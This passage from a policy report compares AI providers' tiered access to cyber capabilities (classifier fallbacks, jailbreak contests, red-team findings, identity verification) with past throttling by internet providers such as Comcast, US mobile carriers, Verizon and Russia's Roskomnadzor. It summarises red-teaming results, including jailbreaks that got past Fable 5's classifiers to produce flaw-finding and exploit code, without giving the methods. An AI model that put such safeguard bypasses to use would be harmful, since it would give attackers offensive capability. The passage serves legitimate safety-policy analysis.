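The weaker fallback model loses most of the ability to build attacks but keeps most of the ability to track down flaws. On the Firefox test, where the model must turn known crashes into working attacks, the fallback cuts success by a factor of ten. On CyberGym, where the model must reproduce a flaw from a description, it lowers the score by less than six points.

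Switching to a weaker model probably reduces the ability measured in the Firefox test more than any token limit that customers would tolerate. Moving from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 lowers the success rate on that test from 88 to 9 percent with no cut in tokens. In AISI's hypothetical example, cutting an agent's tokens by 90 percent lowers its success rate from 30 to 12 percent. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

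The table may overstate or understate the capability a real user of Fable 5 gets. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, whereas Opus 4.8 normally has its own cyber safeguards and may refuse some of the requests that Fable 5 passes to it. But the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model did the early work. That work may not help an attacker much. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests with Fable 5 set to block instead of falling back, the model made no progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

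AISI also tested Mythos 5, which completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic protections such as antivirus software, no model AISI has tested finished all 23 steps, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other. Anthropic withholds roughly this level of ability from ordinary users.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

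A fallback only works if the classifier catches the request. A jailbreak is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful tasks of a kind. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It wants the remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

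In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task. It succeeded on 5 percent of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 73 percent with the older Opus 4.7, both under their default safeguards. Fable 5's result is impressive, but Opus 4.8's matters too because that model answers flagged requests. This fallback gives attackers nothing new, since anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly, but it doesn't reduce the help they could get before Fable 5 came out. The safeguard should be judged on whether it stops the new model from adding risk, which is what Anthropic designed it to do.

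Outside testers had mixed results:

- In a public contest with cash rewards, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones. They were attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar classifiers, and they lacked some tools that real attackers have, such as automated access and the ability to rewind a blocked conversation.
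- A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes.
- Within a few hours, AISI's team found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably extract a complete long task. AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 launched.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It needed five days to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version of those safeguards.

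AISI warned against using its compressed test to rank the safeguards relative to those of other models. Still, the tests suggest the classifiers protect better against long network intrusions than against single questions. Rate limits are also weaker against single questions, so adding one would do little to prevent the harms the classifiers are most likely to miss.

### A suspension and several revisions

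Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The controls barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

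Anthropic's own tests suggest that the bypass gave attackers very little. Opus 4.8 and several models from other companies could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The suspension still exposed a practical weakness in graded access, because a provider can only grade access by things it can check. When a government required a distinction that Anthropic couldn't draw, all users lost access.

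Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company calls this kind of overreach a safety margin: it deliberately stops requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip by, and it set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the categories behind these decisions:

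| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow |

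In the app, "block" means that Opus answers instead of Fable 5. The exploit in the running example falls into the second category. Anthropic says that security professionals do such work routinely, but that it will block the work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

The boundary between the two middle categories, high-risk and low-risk, depends partly on what other widely available models can do. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if those models could also find it, and as high-risk otherwise. As other companies' models improve, more flaw-finding becomes low-risk and Anthropic can allow it. A token limit, by contrast, has to get stricter over time, since newer models do more with fewer tokens.

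Anthropic has loosened its safeguards several times since then. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing, mostly to help people with everyday health and educational questions. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5's, except that Anthropic said it permitted searches for flaws in source code. Anthropic made the same change to Fable 5.1 in September.

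Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anyone can therefore use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks searches for them in compiled programs. The test results also support treating finding flaws separately from exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each caused at least a crash in about 80 percent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

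Robustness stayed about the same. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted patching work and that the other ten were made up of requests that were each acceptable separately. Any system that grades one request at a time can miss harm that comes from combining requests, although none of these attempts produced an attack.

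One thing that did not change was the fallback model. In June, Anthropic had said that its apps would fall back to the most recent Opus model, yet Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8 after Opus 5 came out. The choice makes a big difference on the Firefox test:

| Model | Attempts that ended in a full working exploit |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (the fallback) | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% |
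| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% |

Anthropic may have kept the older model as the fallback because Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 and would presumably have flagged the same requests again. The gap between full and reduced service on this test grew from about 80 points to 89. Users whose requests trigger the classifiers don't benefit when the main model improves, so a fixed fallback becomes a harsher restriction with each release.

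Anthropic also offers some of the stronger, restricted model's abilities to customers without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review. It is open to every customer on the Enterprise plan.

### Checking who the user is

OpenAI started grading access by identity four months before Fable 5. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on February 5, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company begins its argument with the dual-use problem and acknowledges that past restrictions got in the way of good-faith work.

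The pilot has roughly three levels. Ordinary users get a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, while automated monitors look for suspicious activity. Users who meet the program's conditions on identity and trust can do higher-risk security work. Researchers and teams who need more capable or permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only program. Trusted users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits to help defenders pay for its models.

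OpenAI warned that its monitors, while it was adjusting them, might affect people doing legitimate security work. That could mean anything from refusing a request to switching the user to a weaker model, so we can't tell from the warning whether ordinary users flagged by the monitors get reduced service or none.

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Verified engineers got fewer interruptions on these weaker models, but only Glasswing members could use Mythos. The program now has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and all of them include Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2 as of December.

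| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
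| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The engineer in the running example could apply for Defense Access herself if she has a paid plan. She would need a government-issued photo ID and might have to take a live selfie. But writing exploits falls under Red Team Access, and her employer would have to apply for that. An in-house team has to document the company's security program, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show its competence with professional certificates, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government.

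Much of the program concerns the security of customers' accounts. Red Team members need background checks, devices that the organization controls, restrictions on outgoing network traffic and logins that resist phishing. Even Defense Access currently requires customers to replace their API keys (the passwords their software uses) at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules presumably exist because an attacker who took over a verified account would get the stronger model without defeating the classifiers.

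Verified users still face restrictions. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't lift the biology safeguards, and Anthropic has a separate program for life scientists. Members may use their access only on their own organization's systems unless Anthropic approves a particular service for clients. They must also let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

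A competent and well-meaning security firm could fail Anthropic's verification because of its location or its clients. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes among its considerations an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

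The Cyber Verification Program uses much the same idea for hacking as the identity checks that Redwood Research proposed for advanced biology. Verification should make bans more effective, since creating a new company with a credible record takes far longer than creating a new account. But Anthropic can't tell from verification what an approved employee will do next, which is probably why it keeps monitoring users after approving them.

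### Where rate limits fit in

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict dangerous capabilities mainly through weaker models and vetting. Anthropic lists four layers of protection against cyber misuse of Fable 5: classifiers, access controls, safety training, and monitoring after the fact. It does not list limits on speed or volume. The measures in OpenAI's February announcement are similar, namely refusal training, automated monitors, and trusted access.

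The usage limits on Mythos models appear to be meant for managing capacity or revenue. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can take up at most half of the weekly allowance. Customers who reach that cap can buy credits and continue, which would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to stop dangerous users. The program's strictest numerical caps are on the number of approved users. If an organization using the API exceeds its cap of 75 or 25, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

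Anthropic sets general API limits partly to mitigate misuse, and they apply regardless of what a customer asks. They are therefore better seen as a general precaution than as part of the system for grading dangerous abilities.

Even so, Ansari classes rate limits as deployable today, the highest of four grades. The second grade is for mechanisms that need roughly two to three more years of work, the third for those that need five to ten, and the last for ideas that exist only in academic papers. But the top grade means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Ansari gives it to 15 of the 20 mechanisms in the survey, so it doesn't help a government or company much in choosing between them. The ratings seem reasonably consistent. A second person independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one grade on the other two.

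Ansari classifies the adversaries these mechanisms must resist by ability, in three levels, and by role: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, or someone who modifies it through further training. A hostile user can spread requests over many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns. Further training can remove safeguards built into the model, but controls on the platform can survive. A rate limit is a platform control, so it has an advantage over refusal training as long as the modified model still runs on the provider's servers.

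None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Anthropic likewise thinks that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the company's safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anyone running stolen weights on their own computers would avoid Anthropic's classifiers and rate limits.

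## How did network operators use the power to slow traffic?

### Comcast and BitTorrent

In the spring of 2007, some customers of Comcast, then the second-largest US internet provider, found they could no longer share files properly with BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer system, in which users exchange pieces of a file with one another instead of downloading it from a central server. Many people used it to copy films illegally, but film studios and software projects also used it to distribute their own work.

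Robb Topolski, a Comcast subscriber, recorded his computer's internet traffic and found unexpected "reset packets", which computers normally send to close a connection after an error. Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then recorded both ends of a connection at once. Each computer received several resets that appeared to come from the other, but neither had sent any, so some machine in between was forging them. In over a dozen tests, which included lines from other providers for comparison, this happened only on connections coming in to Comcast subscribers.

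The Associated Press ran a simpler test with the King James Bible, which is not under copyright. According to the AP report published by Fox News, the transfer failed in two of three tries and started ten minutes late in the third.

Comcast's explanation changed as the evidence came in. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) from the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how. A spokesman first said the company did not block any application or throttle any traffic. After the tests, Comcast admitted cutting off peer-to-peer uploads but said it did so only when a neighborhood's network was congested. Topolski then reported losing about 40 percent of his BitTorrent uploads at all hours. In July 2008, Comcast conceded that its system cut off uploads regardless of the time of day or the level of congestion.

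The system also targeted users poorly. When Eckersley and colleagues shared a half-megabyte file, they saw the same pattern of resets whether the line had been idle for a day or had uploaded about 500 megabytes. Comcast was therefore interrupting people who barely used the network, while someone who filled it with a different program was unaffected. The resets also seem to have disrupted Lotus Notes, which many businesses used for email and calendars, until Comcast adjusted its equipment.

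Comcast maintained that it only delayed traffic. One of its executives compared a reset to the busy signal that makes a fax machine redial (Cohen, 2008, *Statement of David L. Cohen*). By the company's own figures, it interfered with about a tenth of peer-to-peer uploads, and four in five of those could restart within a minute. A downloader could also usually get the same file from someone else. But an interruption that briefly delayed a popular file could completely block a rare one that only one person had. Topolski, for example, could not share a collection of early wax-cylinder recordings at all. An AI provider that describes a limit as a delay should check whether users eventually finish their work or give up.

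Comcast may also have had a commercial motive, because films on BitTorrent competed with the films it sold through its cable service. Cohen replied that universities with no films to sell also restricted peer-to-peer traffic, including Harvard Medical School and Columbia. This is decent evidence that congestion was a real concern. However, Columbia capped how much data each computer could send in an hour, whatever program it ran. Comcast could have done the same but chose to single out one type of program.

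### The system that replaced the resets

The FCC ordered Comcast to stop, and by the end of 2008 the company had replaced the resets with a system that ignored what customers were doing. Its engineers described the design in Bastian, Klieber and colleagues (2010), *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System*. The thresholds below come from EFF, which summarized them at the time:

1. Software measures traffic in each neighborhood over 15-minute windows. If customers use more than 80 percent of the download capacity or 70 percent of the upload capacity, the network counts as nearly congested.
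2. The software then looks for customers who used more than 70 percent of their own maximum speed during that window, and gives their traffic lower priority.
3. Lower priority has no effect unless the network actually fills up. If it does, those customers' packets may arrive late or not at all.
4. Customers return to normal priority once their use falls below a set level.

This system fit the problem Comcast said it had much better, because it slowed only people who were adding heavily to congestion, and only while the congestion lasted. Comcast began designing it in March 2008 and had it running across its whole network nine months later, which makes it hard to believe Cohen's claim in February that the resets were the least intrusive method that would work. Comcast has since retired the system, according to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards.

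AI providers can copy only part of this design, because a rule against congestion can ignore content, while the danger of an AI model's answer depends mostly on its content. More generally, the trigger for a limit should match the harm. Comcast's resets failed because they were triggered by the name of a program, which was a poor indicator of heavy use.

### A million tests

Catching Comcast took a technically skilled customer and some luck. A decade later, anyone with a phone could check for throttling with an app called Wehe. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019) analyzed 1,045,413 Wehe tests that 126,249 people ran between January 2018 and January 2019. The tests covered 2,735 internet providers in 183 countries and regions.

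The team first recorded the traffic of seven services: YouTube, Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, NBC Sports, Vimeo, Spotify and Skype. When someone runs a test, Wehe replays a recording between the phone and the team's server. It also replays a disguised copy with the 0s and 1s swapped. The packets keep the same sizes and timing, but the operator's equipment can no longer find text such as "googlevideo.com", which marks traffic as YouTube. If the original travels more slowly than the disguised copy, the operator is probably slowing it because of what it contains.

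Mobile speeds vary a lot from moment to moment, so a simple comparison of two averages would raise many false alarms. Wehe takes at least 100 speed samples from each replay and compares them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of samples from the original at or below speed *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the disguised copy. Suppose 90 percent of the original's samples are at or below 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps), but only 20 percent of the copy's are. Then *D* is at least 0.7, which would almost never happen by chance with 100 samples. Wehe flags a difference only if it is significant at the 5 percent level, random subsets of the samples give the same result at least 95 percent of the time, and the average speeds differ by at least 10 percent. It then repeats the test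 and warns the user only if both rounds agree.

Li and colleagues pooled all the tests of each service on each provider and had enough data to judge 144 providers. An operator that caps a service at a fixed speed should produce a cluster of results at that speed, so the researchers looked for clusters that appeared in the originals but not in the disguised copies. On the US carrier Sprint, for instance, YouTube results clustered at 2 and 10 Mbps. The disguised copies also clustered at 10 Mbps, so only the 2 Mbps limit depended on content.

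They found such limits at 30 providers in seven countries: the United States, Canada, Chile, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly all the limits slowed video, most often to 1.5 Mbps. The main exception was Skype, which the Emirati providers blocked completely. To check the method, the team bought SIM cards from the four largest US carriers and ran the tests in the lab. Every case of throttling they saw there also showed up in the data from ordinary users.

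### Rival services got different treatment

The four US carriers slowed the three biggest video services to different degrees:

| Carrier | Limit detected (Mbps) | YouTube tests slowed | Netflix tests slowed | Amazon tests slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1.5 | 74% | 70% | None if encrypted |
| T-Mobile | 1.5 | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| Verizon | 2 or 4 | 63% | 52% | 48% |
| Sprint | 2 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

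The shares are below 100 percent at least partly because carriers sell several plans and slow video only on some of them. Differences between plans can't explain why AT&T slowed Netflix but not encrypted Amazon traffic. T-Mobile also let the first seven megabytes of a Netflix or NBC Sports video through at full speed, and the first six of an Amazon video, but slowed YouTube from the start. A few megabytes at full speed can help a video start quickly, which could help a service compete for impatient viewers.

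Some of this unevenness looks accidental. In the lab, T-Mobile slowed an old recording of Vimeo but not a new one, probably because Vimeo had started using a different web address and T-Mobile's equipment was still set to detect the old one. AT&T's equipment recognized Amazon's videos only when Amazon sent them unencrypted. An operator can therefore unintentionally favor one company over its rivals by failing to update a list.

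The equipment also sometimes applies rules to the wrong traffic. Choffnes, Gill and Mislove, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deployed DPI Middleboxes and Their Implications for Policymakers*, ran experiments between 2015 and 2017 to find which text triggered special treatment. Simple text matching can mistake a web page or e-book containing the word "netflix" for a Netflix video, and they confirmed that rules meant for video sometimes affected other traffic. They recommend that operators worried about load slow traffic regardless of the application, as Comcast eventually did.

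### Slowing did not follow congestion

Operators often justified throttling as a way to protect the network at busy times. If they slowed video only when the network was busy, they should have slowed a larger share of tests between 8 a.m. and midnight than overnight. Li and colleagues could compare day and night for 71 combinations of provider and service. They found no evidence of a difference in 60. Four of the remaining 11 had too few tests to draw a conclusion. In the other seven, operators seemed to slow a smaller share of tests during the day, probably because the network was sometimes already so slow that a limit made no visible difference.

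David Choffnes, one of the researchers, said in a Northeastern University article, "As far as we can tell, it's 24/7, and everywhere." The team's lab phones also had at least 20 Mbps available throughout the video tests, more than ten times the most common limit.

This is strong evidence against the claim that carriers slowed video only when the network needed it. The limits may still have helped with congestion, because a limit that always applies also applies at the busiest hour, and an operator can build a smaller network if all its customers watch at lower quality. But limiting a customer's video at four in the morning does little for other customers. Comcast had shown ten years earlier that an operator can make a limit depend on actual congestion.

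As in Comcast's case, measurements contradicted what Sprint said. Tests by Wehe users showed Sprint slowing Skype video calls for most of 2018, with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹³ that the January results were due to chance. When the researchers asked about this in October, after the slowing of Skype had stopped, a spokesperson said that Sprint "does not single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way". But lab tests in January 2019 showed that Sprint was still singling out particular video services. According to Northeastern University, AT&T also denied treating services differently based on content.

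The harm to viewers was often modest. When the researchers streamed real videos, throttling generally lowered the resolution of YouTube and Netflix. But Netflix and Amazon also limited their own video quality on mobile connections by default, sometimes to below what the carrier's cap allowed. Many viewers who kept the app's default settings would therefore have seen little improvement if their carrier had removed the cap.

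### What the tests could miss

Wehe's users chose to install it, often after reading about net neutrality in the news. More than 60 percent of the tests came from the United States, and the users tended to have expensive phones. The percentages in the table are shares of these users' tests, so they could differ a lot from the shares of all customers. Li and colleagues didn't know which plan each person had, so they couldn't tell how many of the slowed users had knowingly accepted a limit on video.

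The method also detects only limits that depend on the contents of the traffic. If an operator slowed everything from a particular address, or every customer who had used too much data that month, the original and the disguised copy would be equally slow and Wehe would detect no difference. Khandkar and Hanawal (2021), in *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection*, ran Wehe's recordings of encrypted services through a commercial traffic-management device, which failed to identify the services they came from. A network with similar equipment might therefore slow the real Netflix but not Wehe's recording of it.

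These problems mostly make the study miss throttling, so 30 providers is probably an undercount. It also found no content-based throttling at most providers with enough data, including the large US cable companies and the French mobile operators, for whom the practice was illegal.

Measuring AI services this way would be harder. A researcher can disguise a video without changing its size, but rewording a request to an AI model to hide its purpose may change the answer. The model's answers also vary between attempts, so a tester would need many repetitions to distinguish deliberate degradation from chance. Speed would be easier to test than quality. Someone could send flagged and harmless requests of similar length at the same moment and use Wehe's statistical methods to compare the waits.

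### Throttling can waste what it is meant to save

How an operator slows traffic matters as well as which traffic it slows. Some operators police traffic, which means dropping whatever exceeds the limit. The sender then resends the missing packets, so some data crosses part of the network twice. Flach, Terzis and colleagues (2016), in *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing*, looked for policing in 270 billion packets that one of the largest online content providers sent to 28,400 networks. Among transfers that lost any packets, up to 7 percent showed signs of policing, depending on the region. Those transfers lost packets at six times the rate of others on average, and video quality suffered.

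Li and colleagues saw the same effect on US carriers. When they streamed Netflix over Verizon, 23 percent of the packets were repeats. On T-Mobile, the share reached 26 percent just after the full-speed allowance ran out, then settled at 17 percent. AT&T enforced an equally strict limit without the heavy losses by holding packets back and releasing them at a steady 1.5 Mbps. Flach and colleagues also found that gentler methods like this can achieve what operators want without the damage.

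An AI provider wastes almost nothing by rejecting a request before the model starts work, but if it cuts off an agent in the middle of a long task, the agent might have to repeat hours of computation when the user's allowance refills.

### A fire crew over its data limit

A limit can treat all traffic equally and still do serious harm. In the summer of 2018, firefighters from Santa Clara County in California were helping fight the Mendocino Complex fire, then the largest in the state's modern history. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Verizon had cut their department's data speed to 1/200 of normal or less. The plan, which the department thought was unlimited, allowed Verizon to slow the connection after 25 gigabytes in a month, as Snopes explains.

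The slowdown mainly affected a vehicle that served as a mobile command center. Its crew tracked fire engines and other resources from across the country and directed them where they were needed most. The vehicle's usual download speed was 50 Mbps, according to StateScoop. At that speed, 25 gigabytes last just over an hour of continuous use. At 1/200 of that speed, a ten-megabyte map that would normally arrive in under two seconds takes more than five minutes.

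The fire chief, Anthony Bowden, said in a court declaration that Verizon kept the limit in place after his department explained that the slow speeds were interfering with emergency services, KQED reported. Verizon's representatives suggested a plan that cost more than twice as much and, according to CBS News' *Fire Chief*, would not lift the limit until the department switched. Verizon later said it should have removed the limit, Shaban reported in *Verizon*, a Washington Post story.

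Bowden made his declaration in support of a lawsuit to restore net neutrality rules, but equal treatment of traffic would not have solved this problem by itself, because Verizon's limit already applied to everything the vehicle sent and received. The limit failed because it depended on a monthly total, whether or not the network was busy, and because the employees who dealt with the department treated an emergency as a chance to sell a bigger plan. Under a rule like Comcast's later one, the crew would have been slowed only when the local network was nearly full, and would have regained full speed soon after its use dropped.

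People who defend computer networks could be in the same position. A hospital's security team might barely use an AI model for months, then need it heavily on the night of a break-in. That jump in use would look much like an attacker's behavior to an automatic system. A provider with strict limits would need staff who can lift them within minutes, at any hour, for customers whose identity it has already checked.

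### Why sell a slower service that costs no less?

Verizon's staff offered the firefighters a more expensive plan because operators make money from the difference between tiers. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee explain why a company might deliberately make a product worse, even when doing so costs it money. One of their examples is a cheaper IBM laser printer that was essentially the standard model with added instructions that halved its printing speed. IBM could then sell to people who wouldn't pay full price, without letting its business customers buy the standard model for less.

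A made-up example shows how this can hurt customers. Suppose an internet provider has 100 heavy users and 100 light users, and fast service costs it no more than slow service. Each user would pay up to the following amount per month:

| | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| Fast service | $35 | $20 |
| Slow service | $20 | $15 |

If the provider can sell only fast service, its most profitable price is $20. Everyone buys, and it earns $4,000. With two tiers, it can charge $15 for slow service. Heavy users would get $5 of benefit from slow service at that price, so the provider has to leave them at least $5 of benefit on the fast tier, which it can do while charging $30. It now earns 100 × $30 + 100 × $15 = $4,500. Heavy users pay $10 more for the same service as before, and light users get worse service.

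The provider can earn even more by making the slow tier slower. Suppose heavy users then value it at only $16 and light users at $14. The provider has to drop the slow tier's price to $14, but it can raise the fast tier's price to $33, and it earns $4,700. It makes the slow tier worse because that tier's quality limits what it can charge for the fast one.

But Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can also leave the seller and all its customers better off. If heavy users would pay $50 for fast service, a provider with only one tier would charge $50 and not serve light users. Adding a slow tier at $15 brings in the light users and forces the price of fast service down to $45, while revenue rises from $5,000 to $6,000. Whether everyone benefits depends largely on what the seller would have offered otherwise, which outsiders rarely know.

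US carriers' plans fit this theory fairly well. In late 2018, Verizon sold one unlimited plan with DVD-quality video and another with high-definition video. Li and colleagues also found that other providers sold more expensive plans without the limit on video. But charging heavy users more is also an ordinary way to pay for capacity, so these plans don't prove that carriers were damaging the cheap ones. The limits applied around the clock, which makes it more plausible that they were.

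AI companies have the same incentive when they sell several speeds or allowances. A safety rationale could make that incentive harder to detect, because a company that slows unverified users to prevent misuse may also profit when those users pay for a better tier. A limit set to reduce risk shouldn't disappear when a customer pays more.

### Selling priority when capacity is short

A related worry is that companies that sell priority have less reason to end shortages. Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim studied this in *Net Neutrality and Investment Incentives* (2010), using a mathematical model of a queue. In the simplest version of such a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and the system can handle *μ* per minute. The average time from arrival to completion is

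1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Now suppose that some customers buy priority. Their requests arrive at a rate of *λ*₁ and go ahead of everyone else's, interrupting an ordinary request if necessary. The average times become

priority: 1 / (*μ* − *λ*₁)

ordinary: *μ* / [(*μ* − *λ*₁)(*μ* − *λ*)]

Take a system that receives eight requests a minute, half of them with priority, and compare two levels of capacity:

| Capacity (requests per minute) | Everyone equal | Priority | Ordinary | Time saved by priority |
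|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 16 | 7.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |

Expanding capacity by 60 percent makes everyone's service faster, but it cuts the advantage of priority from 40 seconds to five. Few people would pay much to save five seconds. A company that earns a lot from priority could therefore lose money by expanding, even if its customers would be much better off.

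Choi and Kim conclude that selling priority can either reduce or increase investment, because more capacity also makes the basic service more valuable and lets the company charge more for it. Competition should help too, since customers with long waits can switch to a faster rival. The danger is greatest where customers have few alternatives, as many Comcast subscribers did in 2007. Among AI companies, it would be greatest for one with a model that others can't match.

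### The operators' case

Operators had good reasons for some of what they did. A cable company's customers share capacity with their neighbors, and no company builds a network large enough for everyone to use it fully at once. Cohen cited research suggesting that 15 people uploading with BitTorrent could spoil service for hundreds of others in the same area. He also argued that adding capacity wouldn't solve the problem, because peer-to-peer programs were designed to use all the capacity available. Bastian and colleagues add that operators can't plan for some congestion, such as when a local disaster destroys some lines and everyone tries to use the rest.

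Mobile operators face a tighter constraint because all their customers in an area share a limited range of radio frequencies. The Wehe results offer some support for this argument. Li and colleagues found most of the throttling on mobile networks. Of the five North American providers that slowed video over home Wi-Fi, at least three delivered their service by satellite, where capacity is also scarce.

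Lower quality can also be a fair exchange for a lower price. At the time of the study, Amazon's best video setting used 5.8 gigabytes an hour, and its lowest used 0.6. A customer with 25 gigabytes a month could watch for about four hours at the best setting or 42 at the lowest. On a phone's small screen, many people would prefer the extra hours. Under T-Mobile's Binge On program, which began in 2015, customers who accepted slower video could watch it without using up their data allowance, as Choffnes and colleagues describe.

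The best argument for treating traffic unequally is that some uses tolerate delay much better than others. A half-second pause disrupts a phone call but makes no difference to someone uploading a film overnight. Comcast said it interrupted uploads only when the customer wasn't also downloading, and was therefore probably away from the computer. In the queue above, giving some requests priority leaves the average time at 30 seconds when capacity is ten requests a minute. It moves the waiting from some people to others, which is a gain if those who wait longer hardly mind.

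To achieve that gain, the operator has to know which customers mind being slowed down. Comcast guessed from the type of program they were using, and Verizon went by their total data use for the month. Customers' willingness to pay for speed partly reflects how urgent their work is, but it also reflects how much money they have. An operator could instead give every customer the same small monthly allowance of priority to use as they like. A family could use it for video calls, and a fire department could save it for emergencies.

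## How well does slower service hold up against people who want to avoid it?

Few customers of US carriers had a strong reason to fight a cap on video quality. Russia's government created a harder test in 2021 when it slowed Twitter over users' posts, because both the company and its users had reason to resist.

### Russia slows Twitter

On March 10, 2021, Roskomnadzor, the agency that controls online information in Russia, began slowing Twitter because the company had not complied with its requests to delete posts. The agency said it slowed Twitter on all mobile connections and half of landline ones. Russians could still legally use the site. *Throttling Twitter* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) examined eight connections inside the country and found the slowdown on seven, including all four mobile ones. A public website also collected 34,016 measurements from 401 Russian networks that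 showed Twitter running much slower than other sites.

The equipment held Twitter traffic to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second and dropped anything above that rate. US carriers most often limited video to about ten times that speed. The researchers tested with a 383-kilobyte image, which takes about 22 seconds to load at 140 kilobits per second. Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only pictures, sound and video, but it also slowed an address that supplied code Twitter needed to work.

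The equipment identified Twitter traffic by the website's name. Most web traffic is encrypted, but a browser usually sends the site's name in readable form when it opens a connection. One of the names the equipment looked for was "t.co", the address Twitter uses for shortened links. The first version of the rule matched any name containing those four characters, so it also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com. Roskomnadzor took more than a day to correct this. For another three weeks, the equipment still slowed any site whose name ended in "twitter.com", even if Twitter didn't own it. One internet provider reportedly had to route traffic around the new equipment to recover from outages.

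Xue and colleagues confirmed several ways around the slowdown but thought only "power users" were likely to know about and be able to use them. Everyone else had a barely usable Twitter, and many had no way of knowing whether the government or an ordinary fault was responsible.

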